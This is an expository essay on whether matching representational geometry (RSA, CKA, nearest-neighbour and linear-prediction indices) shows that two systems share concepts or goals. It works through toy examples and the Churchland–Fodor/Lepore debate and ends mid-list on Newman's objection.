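# Whether similar internal geometry shows that two systems share concepts or goals

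## What internal geometry is, how it is compared, and what it is said to show

Representational geometry is the pattern of distances or similarities among the internal states a system produces in response to a set of inputs. The system can be an artificial neural network, a brain region, or anything else whose responses researchers can record as lists of numbers. Neuroscientists and machine-learning researchers compare these patterns across networks, and between networks and brains. The patterns often match well, and some people draw large conclusions from this, for example that the two systems have the same concepts, or that an AI system with human-like geometry is more likely to acquire human values. Whether a match supports such a conclusion depends on the conclusion and on what the comparison measures.

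### Internal states and what they are about

A neural network consists of layers of simple units. When an input such as a photograph arrives, each unit in a layer takes on a number, its activation, and the numbers for the whole layer form an activation vector. A layer of 1,000 units thus turns every photograph into a point in a space of 1,000 dimensions. Kriegeskorte and Kievit (2013), in *Representational geometry*, describe brain regions in the same way, with one dimension per neuron and one point per pattern of activity. (In practice a brain recording catches only some of the neurons, or, in functional MRI, the blood flow in small blocks of tissue.)

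The word "representation" causes trouble here, because people use it both for the internal state and for what the state is about. The related word "feature" has the same problem. *What the hell is a representation, anyway?*, a philosopher's introduction for researchers who study the inner workings of AI systems, collects passages in which "feature" means part of a network and others in which it means something out in the world, such as fur or a dog's head. Philosophers separate the two as vehicle and content. On a map, the printed lines are the vehicle and the territory is the content. In what follows, a representation is always the vehicle: an internal state, such as an activation vector, considered apart from what it is about. Its content is what it is about, for example dogs. (What gives a state its content is a disputed question, with a section of its own further on.)

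The distinction between vehicles (the internal states themselves) and content (what those states represent) matters because comparisons of geometry use only the vehicles. Anyone can run them on two tables of numbers with matching rows, whether or not the numbers represent anything.

Comparing vehicles one by one does not work, because two networks that start from different random settings end up with their units in different orders. Unit 17 in one has no particular counterpart in the other, and a brain and a network do not even have the same kind of parts. The solution comes from psychology, where Roger Shepard and Susan Chipman argued in 1970 that the correspondence between mind and world holds between relations. The internal state for a square need not be square, but it should be closer to the internal state for a rectangle than to the one for the taste of a persimmon. They called this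 second-order isomorphism. An isomorphism is a one-to-one correspondence that preserves structure.

Shepard and Chipman had in mind a correspondence between relations among things in the world and relations among mental states. Comparing two systems instead matches relations among one system's states with relations among the other's. *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures* (2026) gives a simple case, in which the similarity between pictures of a cat and a dog inside an image model is close to the similarity between the words "cat" and "dog" inside a language model. This difference is easy to miss, but it matters because the relations inside two systems can match even when both systems misrepresent the world.

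Researchers record the relations in a distance matrix, a table with one row and one column per input. Each cell holds the distance between the system's states for two inputs. Because the rows and columns stand for inputs, not the system's units, researchers can compare the tables of two systems that have nothing physical in common.

### Three small systems

Suppose system A has two units and responds to three inputs, a dog, a wolf and a car. System B has three units, and its states are a copy of A's, rotated and doubled in size. System C uses the same three points as A, but with the points for wolf and car swapped.

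| System | Dog | Wolf | Car | Dog–wolf distance | Dog–car distance | Wolf–car distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | (0.8, 0.6) | (−1, 0) | 0.63 | 2 | 1.90 |
| B | (0, 2, 0) | (0, 1.6, 1.2) | (0, −2, 0) | 1.26 | 4 | 3.79 |
| C | (1, 0) | (−1, 0) | (0.8, 0.6) | 2 | 0.63 | 1.90 |

A and B differ in every coordinate, but every distance in B is exactly twice the corresponding distance in A. In both systems, dog and wolf are close together and car is far from them. In C, dog is next to car.

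### Four indices

A similarity index is any number that measures how closely two geometries match. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023) lists more than thirty. Most of the evidence in this field comes from four of them or close variants. In the formulas, $X$ and $Y$ are the two systems' activation tables, with one row for each of $n$ inputs and one column per unit, and $x_i$ and $y_i$ are the rows for input $i$.

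**Representational similarity analysis (RSA)** takes the distance for every pair of inputs in each system and correlates the two lists:

$$\mathrm{RSA}(X,Y)=\rho\big(\{\lVert x_i-x_j\rVert\}_{i<j},\ \{\lVert y_i-y_j\rVert\}_{i<j}\big)$$

Here $\rho$ is usually Spearman's rank correlation, which, as *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment* (2026) notes, depends only on the order of the distances. With ordinary (Euclidean) distances, the score doesn't change if you rotate a system's states, enlarge them uniformly, or distort them in any way that keeps the distances in the same order, so A and B score exactly 1.

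That result depends on the choice of distance. A popular alternative is the correlation distance, which is one minus the correlation between two activation vectors, taken across units. Rotation can change this distance. Using it for A and B lowers the RSA score from 1 to about 0.87, even though B is a perfect copy. With only two units, the correlation can only be 1 or −1, so the distance between the dog and the wolf in A is zero. Readers therefore need to know which distance a paper used to interpret its RSA score.

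**Linear centered kernel alignment (CKA)** works with inner products in place of distances. After one has subtracted each unit's average, so that the columns of $X$ and $Y$ are centred on zero, the formula is

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\lVert Y^{\top}X\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^{\top}X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^{\top}Y\rVert_F}$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The same number results from writing down, for each system, the matrix of inner products between every two inputs, and then taking the cosine of the angle between the two matrices. It runs from 0 to 1. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, proposed CKA for neural networks and showed that rotation and uniform scaling leave it unchanged, while stretching some directions more than others does not.

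RSA and CKA were developed in different fields, but Williams (2025) showed in *An Equivalence Between Representational Similarity Analysis and Centered Kernel Alignment* that they are nearly the same method. The squared distance between two states is $\lVert x_i\rVert^2+\lVert x_j\rVert^2-2\,x_i^{\top}x_j$. The first term is constant along each row of the distance matrix and the second is constant down each column, so centring the matrix (subtracting row and column averages) removes both. This leaves the centred matrix of inner products times −2, and that factor cancels when one takes the cosine between the two systems' matrices. RSA with squared distances, centring and a cosine comparison therefore equals linear CKA. The proof does not cover RSA with rank correlation.

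Centring also matters in practice. Williams points out that without it, two arrangements of three points in a plane can never score below about a third, however much they differ. For A and C, the score is 0.55 without centring and 0.30 with it.

**Mutual nearest neighbours** disregards most of the distance matrix. For each input one finds the $k$ inputs whose states lie closest to it in each system, the sets $S_X(i)$ and $S_Y(i)$, and averages the overlap:

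$$m(X,Y)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{\lvert S_X(i)\cap S_Y(i)\rvert}{k}$$

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, adopted this index after CKA had shown only a very weak trend. They reasoned that the precise similarity between unrelated things, such as an orange and Bill Gates, may not matter much. Rotation and uniform scaling do not change the score, nor does rearranging distant points if each point keeps the same nearest neighbours.

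**Linear prediction** drops distances altogether. One fits the weights $W$ that best reproduce one system's activations from the other's, and reports the share of variance that the fit accounts for:

$$R^2(Y\to X)=1-\frac{\min_W\lVert X-YW\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X\rVert_F^2}$$

Applying any invertible linear map to the predictor $Y$, meaning any reversible combination of rotating, stretching and shearing, leaves the score unchanged because the weights adjust to compensate. For the target $X$, only rotation and uniform scaling leave the score unchanged. The index is therefore asymmetric, so a large network may predict a sparse brain recording very well even if the recording predicts the network badly.

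The scores for the three small systems come out as follows.

| Index | Changes that leave it the same | A with B | A with C |
|---|---|---|---|
| RSA (Euclidean distance, rank correlation) | Rotation, uniform scaling, any distortion that keeps distances in order | 1 | −1 |
| Linear CKA | Rotation, uniform scaling | 1 | 0.30 |
| Mutual nearest neighbours (k = 1) | Rotation, uniform scaling, moves that keep neighbourhoods intact | 1 | 0 |
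| Linear prediction | Any invertible linear map of the predictor; rotation and uniform scaling of the target | 1 | 1 |

In the last row, linear prediction gives a perfect score even though C puts the dog beside the car. This happens because a linear map plus a shift can carry any three points that do not lie on one line onto any other three. Kornblith and colleagues proved more generally that if invertible linear maps do not change an index, and the systems have at least as many units as there are inputs, then all systems whose activation tables have full rank get the same score. This is why careful users of linear prediction fit the weights on some inputs and test them on others.

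### What an index should ignore

There is a good argument for ignoring invertible linear maps when comparing networks. Applying such a map to a layer's activations and its inverse to the next layer's weights leaves the network's output unchanged, so the map seems to make no difference to how the network works. Kornblith and colleagues reply that it does affect training, because gradient descent, the usual training method, learns fastest along the directions in which activations vary most. They also found that networks with different random starting points develop similar large directions of variation, a similarity that an index ignoring scale cannot detect. Rotation is safer to ignore, but there are exceptions. Klabunde and colleagues mention word representations in which one axis runs from "bright" to "dark". After a rotation, the axes would no longer have such readable meanings.

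This dispute rests on a question about the readout, the later part of a system that uses a representation to produce an output or a choice. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) argues that choosing which changes an index ignores means assuming which readouts count. An index that ignores every invertible linear map suits a linear readout with weights of any size, which can use a faint signal as well as a strong one. If large weights are penalized, faint signals are less useful, and an index that ignores only rotation and uniform scaling fits better. Nothing outside the comparison settles which assumption is right. According to *A Better Metric Will Not Save You* (2026), the field has no external criterion for a good similarity score and can test an index only against controls internal to the comparison.

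All four indices also depend on how the experimenter pairs the inputs, for example by deciding that the first row of A's table and the first row of B's table both belong to the dog. C has the same three points as A with two labels exchanged, and this alone changes the RSA score from 1 to −1. Only one of the six ways to pair A's points with B's gives a score of 1. When Huh and colleagues compare image models with language models, they take the pairs from Wikipedia, giving a picture to one model and its caption to the other. This is a sensible procedure, but it matters for concepts because people decided which points belong to the dog when they put the data set together, and the geometry by itself does not identify them.

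### What a match is said to show

Some researchers draw much broader conclusions than others. Huh and colleagues report that networks of different kinds are growing more alike in their geometry, and hypothesise that the networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. Wynn and Sucholutsky (2023), in *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values*, extend the question to values. They collected people's judgments of how similar various described actions are, along with moral and other value judgments of the same actions. They then trained AI agents to choose among the actions, using the human value judgments as reward. Agents whose similarity structure was closer to the human one explored more safely and generalised better, across ten aspects of value including honesty and fairness. Rane, Sucholutsky and Ho (2023), in *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite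 for Value Alignment*, argue that what a person can value depends on the concepts the person has, so an AI system must share those concepts before it can share the values. If they are right, shared concepts are necessary for shared values but may still be far from sufficient.

It helps to separate four claims that a match might support, in rising order of strength:

1. Same relations: the two systems arrange the tested inputs in the same pattern of distances.
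2. Same information: whatever a readout could extract from one system's states, a readout could extract from the other's.
3. Same concept: both systems have, for example, the concept of a dog.
4. Same goal: both systems are trying to bring about the same thing.

On the tested inputs alone, "same relations" is a stronger claim than "same information". An exact match of distances (up to overall size) guarantees that each system's states are a linear function of the other's, give or take a shift, but perfect prediction does not guarantee matching distances. A and C predict each other perfectly yet differ in which things they represent as alike, and *Contravariance Theory* (2026) proves more generally that perfect linear prediction does not force a perfect CKA score. "Same information" still ranks higher because it also covers untested inputs, and because real matches are inexact. An RSA score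 of 0.9 leaves room for a small difference in geometry on which a readout might depend. Alex Williams explains in The Transmitter's *Mind over metrics* that a high prediction score means one system carries the information needed to reconstruct the other, while a high geometric score means the two organise their information in the same way.

Two systems can have the same information without having the same concepts. Kriegeskorte and Kievit observe that the retina has all the information about visual stimuli that any region of the brain has, since later stages can lose information from the eye but never add to it. Yet few people would say that a retina has the concept of a dog. *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity* (2026) gives some evidence that the same is true of artificial systems. In its experiments, success at translating one system's states into another's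 did not imply that the two were consistent in their concepts.

Philosophers disagree about the details, but having the concept of a dog usually involves being able to tell dogs from other things in new cases, drawing inferences (a dog is an animal, it may bite), thinking about dogs when none is around, and having those thoughts be about dogs in particular rather than furry things in general. Much of this concerns a state's functional role, meaning what causes it and how it affects other states and behaviour. An index of geometry measures little of this. *The Geometry of Updates* (2026) proves that RSA depends only on the pairwise distances among internal states. Two systems could therefore use identical states in entirely different ways and still score 1.

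The phrase "same concept" is ambiguous. *Concept Representations in Vector Space* (2026) contrasts a philosophical tradition that treats concepts as public, and so shared by definition, with experiments in which people differ considerably over what falls under a concept. Distinguishing a concept from each person's private understanding of it, which philosophers sometimes call a conception, resolves part of the conflict. Two people can both have the concept of a dog even if only one of them thinks a dingo is a dog. Conceptions can overlap to different degrees, and a graded index seems better suited to measuring that overlap than to determining whether two systems have the same public concept.

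A system is usually understood to have a goal when it selects actions because they lead to some outcome, and looks for another route if the first is blocked. This requires the system both to represent the outcome and to be motivated to bring it about. Two systems can therefore represent the same thing but have different goals, as an arsonist and a firefighter do with fire.

### Two senses of "ground"

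Saying that matching geometry supports one of these claims can mean two things. It can mean that the geometry makes the claim true, as being unmarried is part of what makes a man a bachelor. On this view, having the concept of a dog is having states arranged in a certain way. Or it can mean that the geometry is evidence for the claim, as a bare ring finger is evidence that a man is a bachelor.

For evidence, the rule is that a match supports a claim only so far as the match would be less likely if the claim were false. In symbols, what counts is the ratio

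$$\frac{P(\text{match}\mid\text{claim true})}{P(\text{match}\mid\text{claim false})}$$

and one multiplies the odds one gave the claim beforehand by this number. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds where they were, however impressive the score.

Take the perfect RSA score for A and B. If B's three states bore no relation to A's, so that all six orderings of the distances were equally likely, a score of 1 would still turn up one time in six. The ratio in favour of "same relations, and not by accident" is then at most 6, which is something, but not a lot for a perfect score. More inputs would help. (Raw CKA scores can run high in small samples too, as *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) notes, and the section on comparisons between AI models deals with the corrections.)

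The same score is weak evidence that A and B both have the concept of a dog, because both systems might instead be responding to fur. Dogs and wolves have fur and cars do not, so two fur detectors would produce the same distances as reliably as two systems that have the concept. The ratio between these two explanations is therefore about 1, and adding a thousand more photographs of ordinary dogs, wolves and cars would not raise it. A few photographs of hairless dogs and fur-covered cars might, because the two explanations predict different geometries for them. The match is even weaker evidence of a shared goal, since the distances among dog, wolf and car would presumably be the same whether the systems were built to protect dogs or to catch them.

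The claim that matching geometry makes it true that two systems share a concept does not depend on such ratios. It implies that a match of the right kind settles the question, so a single clear case of such a match without a shared concept would refute it. That case would hardly count against treating geometry as evidence, because evidence can be useful even if it is occasionally misleading.

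## The philosophical dispute over concepts as positions in a similarity space

The philosopher Paul Churchland held that a concept is a position or region in a network's activation space, a view known as state-space semantics. On this view, the right kind of similarity in shape between two minds' activation spaces makes their concepts similar. The Rutgers University philosophers Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore argued against him through most of the 1990s. Two researchers at Churchland's university tried to answer Fodor and Lepore's objections with a measurement that was a forerunner of RSA.

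### From axes to shapes

Churchland's early version relied on the axes of the space. As Townsend explains in *Representation in Neural Networks* (2023), each hidden unit (a unit between a network's input and its output) stood for some property, and its activation represented how much the input had that property. One of Churchland's examples was a colour space with three axes, each coding for a range of wavelengths.

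Treating concepts as positions in a similarity space works for one mind but makes two minds hard to compare. If a concept is a location along certain axes, your concept and mine are comparable only if our axes mean the same. Fodor and Lepore pointed out in 1992 that a theory meant to explain when two concepts have the same meaning now has to explain when two axes do, which is the same problem.

In 1998 Churchland stopped using the axes of the space to define content. João Fonseca's review of the dispute, *De uma semântica conceptual para uma neurosemântica*, describes the new account, in which a point gets its content from its position relative to all the other contentful points in the space, together with its causal relations to stable features of the outside world. Churchland's example is a pair of imaginary networks that sort faces into four families. Averaging a network's states for one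 family's faces gives a prototype, and the four prototypes form the corners of a solid. The two networks' solids sit at different places and angles but have the same shape, so the networks group the families in the same way. The number of units no longer matters, because a solid can have the same shape in a space of three dimensions or three hundred.

Churchland also proposed a formula. If $d$ is the length of an edge in one solid and $d'$ the length of the corresponding edge in the other, then

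$$\text{similarity}=1-\text{average of }\frac{\lvert d-d'\rvert}{d+d'}$$

Churchland's formula isn't a good one. In the previous section's example, B is a copy of A at twice the size, and C is A with wolf and car swapped. The formula gives A and B a score of 0.67 and A and C a score of 0.65, so it hardly distinguishes a scaled copy from a scrambled one. Townsend also found that its results could conflict with those of Aarre Laakso and Garrison Cottrell's index, which Churchland ended up relying on.

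### The colour networks

*How Can I Know What You Think?* (Laakso and Cottrell, 1998) compared the hidden layers of different networks using what is now called RSA, with Euclidean distance and Pearson correlation. This measure gives A and B a score of 1, and A and C a score of −0.61. A longer version followed in 2000.

Laakso and Cottrell trained small networks to sort 627 colour samples into red, yellow, green, blue and purple, using measurements of the light from each sample at wavelengths across the visible spectrum. They encoded these measurements in four ways to imitate species with different sense organs.

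| Encoding | Input units | What the network receives |
|---|---|---|
| Real | 12 | Light intensity at 12 wavelengths, each a number from 0 to 1 |
| Binary | 96 | The same 12 intensities as eight-digit binary numbers |
| Gaussian | 60 | The same 12 intensities, each as a bump of activity over five units |
| Sequential | 3 | The sample's number in the list, one unit per digit |

The sequential encoding sounds hopeless, but the list was sorted by colour, so a sample's number carries some information about its category.

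They trained five networks for each encoding, each with three hidden units and different random starting weights. Networks with the same encoding correlated above 0.87. Correlations between networks with different encodings were all above 0.8 among the real, binary and Gaussian encodings, and somewhat lower when one network used the sequential encoding. In a second experiment they varied the hidden layer from one to ten units, using the real encoding (now with all 61 wavelengths) and the sequential one. Networks with one or two hidden units failed to learn. The rest agreed closely across sizes, with an average correlation of 0.934 within each encoding. Correlations between the hidden layers and the inputs averaged only 0.23 for the real encoding and 0.33 for the sequential one, so the networks had not simply copied the layout of their inputs.

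Laakso and Cottrell concluded that individuals with different sense organs and different numbers of neurons may represent the world in similar ways. Their evidence is good for numbers of neurons but weaker than it looks for sense organs, because the real and Gaussian inputs already correlated at nearly 1 with each other, and the binary inputs at about 0.6 with both. Only the sequential encoding differed enough to represent a different sense. In the second experiment, the correlation between real and sequential networks was about 0.3. Laakso and Cottrell attribute the low correlation to shorter training, and they may be right, but their conclusion about sense organs depends most on this comparison.

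All the networks also had to learn the same five labels. If two networks each put the reds in one cluster and the yellows in another, the distances between colours in one will correlate with those in the other, even if the two networks arrange the clusters quite differently. Townsend repeated the colour experiments with similar results, then tested for this in networks that recognise faces.

### The face networks

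Townsend used two sets of photographs, one from California with eight pictures of each of ten people, and one from Yale with eleven pictures of each of fifteen people. For each set he trained 20 networks with 80 hidden units and 105 with 5 to 25. Every network named the right person in 91 to 99 per cent of the photographs held back from training. He then compared the networks in three ways, using the distances among all photographs (as Laakso and Cottrell had done), among the prototypes (one per person), and among photographs of the same person.

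| Distances compared | California, 80 units | California, 5–25 units | Yale, 80 units | Yale, 5–25 units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All photographs | 0.94 | 0.83 | 0.88 | 0.74 |
| Prototypes | 0.81 | 0.07 | 0.82 | 0.07 |
| Photographs of one person | 0.66 | under 0.1 | 0.87 | 0.23 |

The small networks score 0.83 and 0.74 on Laakso and Cottrell's index, yet they have almost nothing in common in how they arrange the people. (The small networks also differed from one another in size, while the large ones did not, so having few units may not be the whole cause.)

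A rough calculation explains the gap. Suppose two networks each map all photographs of a person to a single point, and the distances between these points vary by 15 per cent around their average, independently in the two networks. If a share $p$ of all pairs of photographs shows the same person twice, the expected correlation between the two networks' distances over all pairs is $p/(p+0.15^2)$. This gives 0.80 for the Californian set, where $p$ is 0.089, and 0.73 for the Yale set. Both values are close to what Townsend measured, although the calculation assumes no agreement between the networks on which people look alike. With five equally common colours, $p$ is about 0.2 and the expected correlation is 0.90, so shared labels alone could account for much of Laakso and Cottrell's result.

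Churchland's theory concerns the solid formed by the prototypes, so the prototype row is the relevant one. The larger networks do well in that row, though Townsend doubted that people would agree with how the networks ordered faces by resemblance. The results were better for colour, where the prototypes in Townsend's own networks formed a consistent arrangement that matched the relations in human colour judgements.

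### Similar in what respect?

One argument in Fodor and Lepore's main reply, *All at Sea in Semantic Space* (1999), is that similarity, unlike identity, is always similarity in some respect, such as colour or price. Which respect is meant can matter. In a space of faces with nose width as one axis, nearby faces may look alike. If the weight of the face's owner replaces nose width, they no longer will.

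Comparing distances inside trained networks partly answers the objection, because training determines which differences between inputs affect the activations most, but the experimenter still chooses what to measure. Kieval (2022), in *Mapping representational mechanisms with deep neural networks*, traces RSA back to connectionist work like Churchland's and gives an example from brain imaging. In recordings from the inferior temporal cortex, a region involved in recognising objects, the pattern that separates faces from bodies is clear when researchers include only the most responsive blocks of tissue. It fades as they add more and has almost disappeared at 10,000 blocks. Kieval thinks there are good theoretical reasons to believe the pattern is real and that the extra blocks add noise. However, those reasons come from outside the geometry, which is roughly what Fodor and Lepore would have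 predicted.

### Whether similar content is enough

Fodor and Lepore also ask what use a notion of similar meaning would be, even if we had one. A theory of meaning should give the conditions under which a sentence is true, and "Nixon is dead" is true if and only if Nixon is dead. If "dead" expressed only something similar to being dead, the sentence might be true when Nixon was in a coma on his deathbed but still alive. Weakening "true" to "roughly true" doesn't help, because nobody would call "dogs are cats" roughly true, even though dogs and cats have a good deal in common.

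Churchland could answer that a state space may contain sharp boundaries, so that a state is either on the "dead" side or not, however close to the boundary it is. But then the boundary determines when the sentence is true, and the boundary is part of the readout, which an index of distances doesn't measure. Two networks could have the same distances between states to three decimal places and still classify the comatose patient differently. I don't see how a better index could remove this objection.

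Fodor and Lepore consider composition a harder case for similarity. "Brown dog" gets its meaning from "brown" and "dog", which works because each word contributes the same meaning wherever it occurs. They argue that mere similarity of meaning doesn't carry over from parts to wholes. Take one sentence about a leopard on a mat and another about a damaging explosion. "Cat" is close in meaning to "leopard" in the first sentence, because both animals are felines. "Leopard" is close in meaning to "explosion" in the second, because both things are dangerous, but no word in the second sentence is close in meaning to "cat".

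The example starts by comparing things as felines and ends by comparing them as dangers. A single space with a fixed distance measure limits the effect of such shifts. If "cat" lies within one unit of "leopard", and "leopard" within one unit of "explosion", then "cat" lies within two units of "explosion", so similarity weakens along the chain only at a limited rate. The rest of the objection depends on whether a network combines words in a way that turns small differences between words into small differences between sentences. This is an empirical question, and comparing the states for single words does not answer it. Fodor and Lepore's argument about translation depends on the same question, because a finite method for translating infinitely many sentences has to build them up from words.

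Lastly, Fodor and Lepore argue that similarity can't support explanations of action. Someone who wants something and believes they must act in a certain way to get it will normally try to act that way. The explanation fails if what they want is only similar to what the belief is about. A woman who wants a diamond and believes that ten dollars will buy an imitation has no reason to spend the ten dollars. They also remark that small differences can matter a great deal, as with two landscapes that are alike except that one has a tiger in it.

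A fairly good reply to this is that a desire and a belief within a single mind can both use the same internal state. Each person's reasoning can therefore rely on identical states, and similarity is needed only to relate one mind to another. The problem returns when an observer predicts what one system will do from its geometric resemblance to another, since the prediction may be wrong where a small difference between them has large consequences.

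### What the dimensions mean

If a concept gets its content from its position along a set of axes, a theory must also explain what gives the axes their content. Fodor and Lepore find two difficulties with this. First, a theory could place apples in a space of colours or red in a space of fruits, and the geometry does not determine which axes are right. Second, locating the axes in a further space raises the same question about that space's axes, which leads to a regress. A theorist could stop the regress by allowing only sensory properties as axes, but Fodor and Lepore regard this as a return to an old and implausible empiricism.

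Churchland avoids most of this problem by using relative positions. Distances stay the same under rotation, so no axis needs a meaning of its own. Real networks also seldom have axes that anyone could name. Churchland examined a face-recognition network with 80 hidden units that Cottrell had helped build, and found that the image that most excited each unit was a diffuse pattern covering the whole face. No unit was devoted to noses or mouths. Fonseca concludes that it makes no sense to ask for the content of a single axis in such a network.

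But the revised theory also includes causal relations to the world, and Fodor and Lepore ask a good question about these. If a state can be about red because red things cause it, why can't a state be about dogs because dogs cause it? Its position in the space would then not be needed to explain what it is about. The question is more pressing when researchers compare networks. Laakso and Cottrell assume that each state is labeled with the stimulus that produced it, so a causal relation determines which point counts as "red" before anyone computes a distance.

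Researchers can sometimes recover the labels from the geometry alone. Townsend describes an experiment in which Raizada and Connolly recorded six people's brain activity for eight categories of stimulus, then treated each person's labels in turn as unknown. They tried every way of assigning the eight labels to that person's eight patterns and kept the one that best fitted the similarities found in the other people. This got 44 of 48 labels right, which supports Churchland's belief that there will generally be only one good way to fit two solids together. But the researchers already knew that everyone had seen the same eight categories. The method matches patterns to a given list of labels, and it would return a best fit even if the list were wrong.

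### A rock with an extra dimension

The remaining objection to the spaces themselves concerns people whose spaces share only some dimensions. Churchland had argued that a small space can sit inside a larger one with its solids intact. Fodor and Lepore reply that a concept may not stay the same when this happens. Suppose my concept ROCK is a region in a space whose three dimensions run from hard to soft, black to white, and heavy to light. Your ROCK lies in the same place on those three dimensions, but your space also has a dimension of animacy, and you believe that rocks are more animate than turtles. It seems wrong to call our concepts similar just because they match on the three dimensions we share.

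Some made-up numbers show how an index of distances handles this.

| Thing | Hardness | Darkness | Weight | Animacy (your space only) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Brick | 1 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Cat | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 1 |

On the three shared dimensions, our distances are identical and their correlation is 1. In your full space, your rock is farther from the brick, and the correlation with my distances falls to 0.49. The example therefore refutes the method of comparing only the shared part of two spaces. But Laakso and Cottrell's index uses every dimension, so it detects the strange belief if some of the tested items differ in animacy. Fodor and Lepore's claim that similarity is undefined between spaces with different dimensions no longer holds.

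Their related complaint that nothing determines how much each dimension should count does hold. If the animacy scale in the table runs from 0 to 0.5 instead of 0 to 1, the correlation rises from 0.49 to 0.99, though your beliefs about rocks haven't changed. In a trained network, nobody has to pick the scale because the activations already have definite sizes. But whether a large activation is also important for meaning again depends on the readout.

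A similarity score also doesn't determine how much two people can differ and still share a concept. In another of their examples, you know how far Nebraska is from Guadalajara, and I have never heard of Guadalajara. Most people would say that we both have the concept of Nebraska, but the person with the living rocks is a harder case. An index can rank the two cases, but someone has to decide where to draw the line, and on what grounds.

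### Neural spaces and semantic spaces

The axes in that table are properties of things, such as hardness, while the axes in Laakso and Cottrell's networks are units. Fodor and Lepore's main objection is that Churchland slid from the first kind of space to the second. They had asked how people with different beliefs can have similar concepts, which is a question about semantic spaces. He replied by explaining how creatures with different numbers of neurons can be in similar brain states. To answer the question about meaning, he also needed the premise that whenever two neural states correspond in this way, their contents correspond too. Fodor and Lepore found no argument for that premise in his work.

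The view that minds are physical doesn't imply that states at corresponding points of two different networks have the same content. At its strongest, it implies that brain states of exactly the same kind have the same content, and these states are not of exactly the same kind. They correspond only under a particular method of comparison, and anyone who infers shared content from that correspondence has to show that the method preserves meaning.

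The supplement to *Some pitfalls of measuring representational similarity using representational similarity analysis* describes two people who represent a dog along different dimensions. One represents it as small in size and medium in speed, and the other as small in usefulness and medium in furriness. The dog occupies the same position in both spaces, but the two people think different things about it. The supplement argues that many of Fodor and Lepore's objections therefore also apply to RSA.

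Fodor and Lepore add that even a state's functional role can change while the neurons and their connections to one another stay the same. For example, a certain pattern of activity in a group of neurons might make an animal flee. If the group were put into a larger brain with its internal connections intact, the same pattern might no longer have that effect, because the effect depends on which other neurons the group connects to.

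Churchland's theory can answer the case of the dog, because he required matching causal relations as well as matching positions, and the states for size and for usefulness have different causes. But if this answer is right, geometry alone does not make two concepts the same or similar. At most it does so in combination with facts about causes, which an index of distances doesn't measure.

Churchland also gave a more radical answer. In 1996 he wrote that connectionism was not trying to solve Fodor and Lepore's problem, which centred on language, because it dealt with a form of cognition found throughout the animal kingdom. Fonseca thinks this undercuts most of their objections, since the two sides want theories of different things, but he also thinks Churchland wanted it both ways. If state-space semantics is about something more basic than concepts, a match in geometry can't show that two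 systems share a concept. Fonseca thinks this conclusion is right for simple networks like the ones in these experiments, which respond to whatever is in front of them and can't recall it later.

Churchland's *Neurosemantics* (2009) still addresses the problem of how to map one person's concepts onto another's while preserving their meaning. By 2012, according to Townsend, he was describing activation spaces as conceptual landscapes, in which the distances between points reflect real similarities and differences in the world. Perhaps, then, two maps that both fit the same territory are both maps of it, which would supply the missing premise. Townsend's colour networks offer some support for this. But two different territories can have the same layout, so a good fit alone does not determine which one a map represents.

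Better indices measure the match between neural spaces more accurately, but they can't supply an argument that matching spaces have similar contents. This is a serious objection to the claim that similar geometry is what makes two systems share a concept. It is a weaker objection to using geometry as evidence, which requires only that neural spaces with similar shapes usually have similar contents in the kind of system under study. Fodor and Lepore saw no reason to expect even that, but experiments can test it.

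## What different theories of content imply about matching geometry

Churchland's theory is one account of how internal states get their content. Other accounts set different conditions for two systems to share a concept, and these conditions determine how strongly a geometric match supports the claim that they share one. A thought experiment that the philosopher Hilary Putnam published in 1975 shows clearly how the accounts differ.

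Putnam imagined a planet, Twin Earth, that is exactly like Earth except that the liquid in its rivers and taps is a different compound from H₂O, which he called XYZ. It looks, tastes and behaves like water. Everyone on Earth has a double there. Suppose that in 1750, before anyone knew the chemistry of water, a person on Earth and their double have brains in exactly the same states, ignoring the water in their bodies. Putnam held that the two still mean different things by "water". The person on Earth refers to H₂O and the double refers to XYZ.

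Any similarity index would give these two thinkers a perfect score. Both respond to a glass of H₂O just as they respond to a glass of XYZ, so their distance matrices are identical for any set of inputs. If Putnam is right that they nevertheless have different concepts, matching geometry is not enough for two systems to share a concept. But not every theory of content implies that their concepts differ.

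### Content as resemblance to the world

On structural theories, states get their content because the relations among them resemble relations among things in the world. Robert Cummins (1989, 1996) and Gerard O'Brien and Jon Opie (2004) defended such theories. In *Similarity-Based Cognition*, Segundo-Ortin and Hutto illustrate the idea with a map of Sydney, which is useful because its marks are arranged in the same pattern as the streets and buildings.

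Facchin, in *Maps, simulations, spaces and dynamics*, points out that philosophers use the term "structural representation" for several things. Sometimes they mean a single state with parts arranged like the parts of what it represents, as in a map of Europe. At other times they mean a range of states that mirrors a range of things in the world, as in a thermometer, where a higher column of mercury means a hotter room. O'Brien and Opie's theory and Churchland's are both of the second kind.

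Geometric measures also compare whole ranges of states, so they bear on theories of the second kind. They have little bearing on theories of the first kind, because a distance matrix contains no information about how the parts of an object fit together, as Mamak and Miłkowski note in *Meaning from matching* (2025).

If content is resemblance of this second kind, two systems share a concept when their states occupy corresponding places in structures that resemble the same part of the world. A match between systems then seems valuable. If A's states resemble some domain and B's states match A's, then B's states should resemble the domain too. This is true of perfect matches, but imperfect ones guarantee much less. Let $r_{AB}$ be the correlation between the two systems' distances, and let $r_{AW}$ and $r_{BW}$ be each system's correlation with some set of distances in the world, such as the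 genetic distances between species. Then

$$r_{BW}\ \ge\ r_{AB}\,r_{AW}-\sqrt{(1-r_{AB}^2)(1-r_{AW}^2)}$$

If the two correlations on the right are both 0.9, B's correlation with the world is at least 0.62. If they are both 0.7, the minimum is slightly below zero.

### Newman's objection

Structural theories also face the problem that resemblance is too easy to find. The mathematician Max Newman raised this objection in 1928 against Bertrand Russell, who had held that we know only the structure of the external world.

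1. Take any collection of objects and any relation among them, such as "is heavier than".
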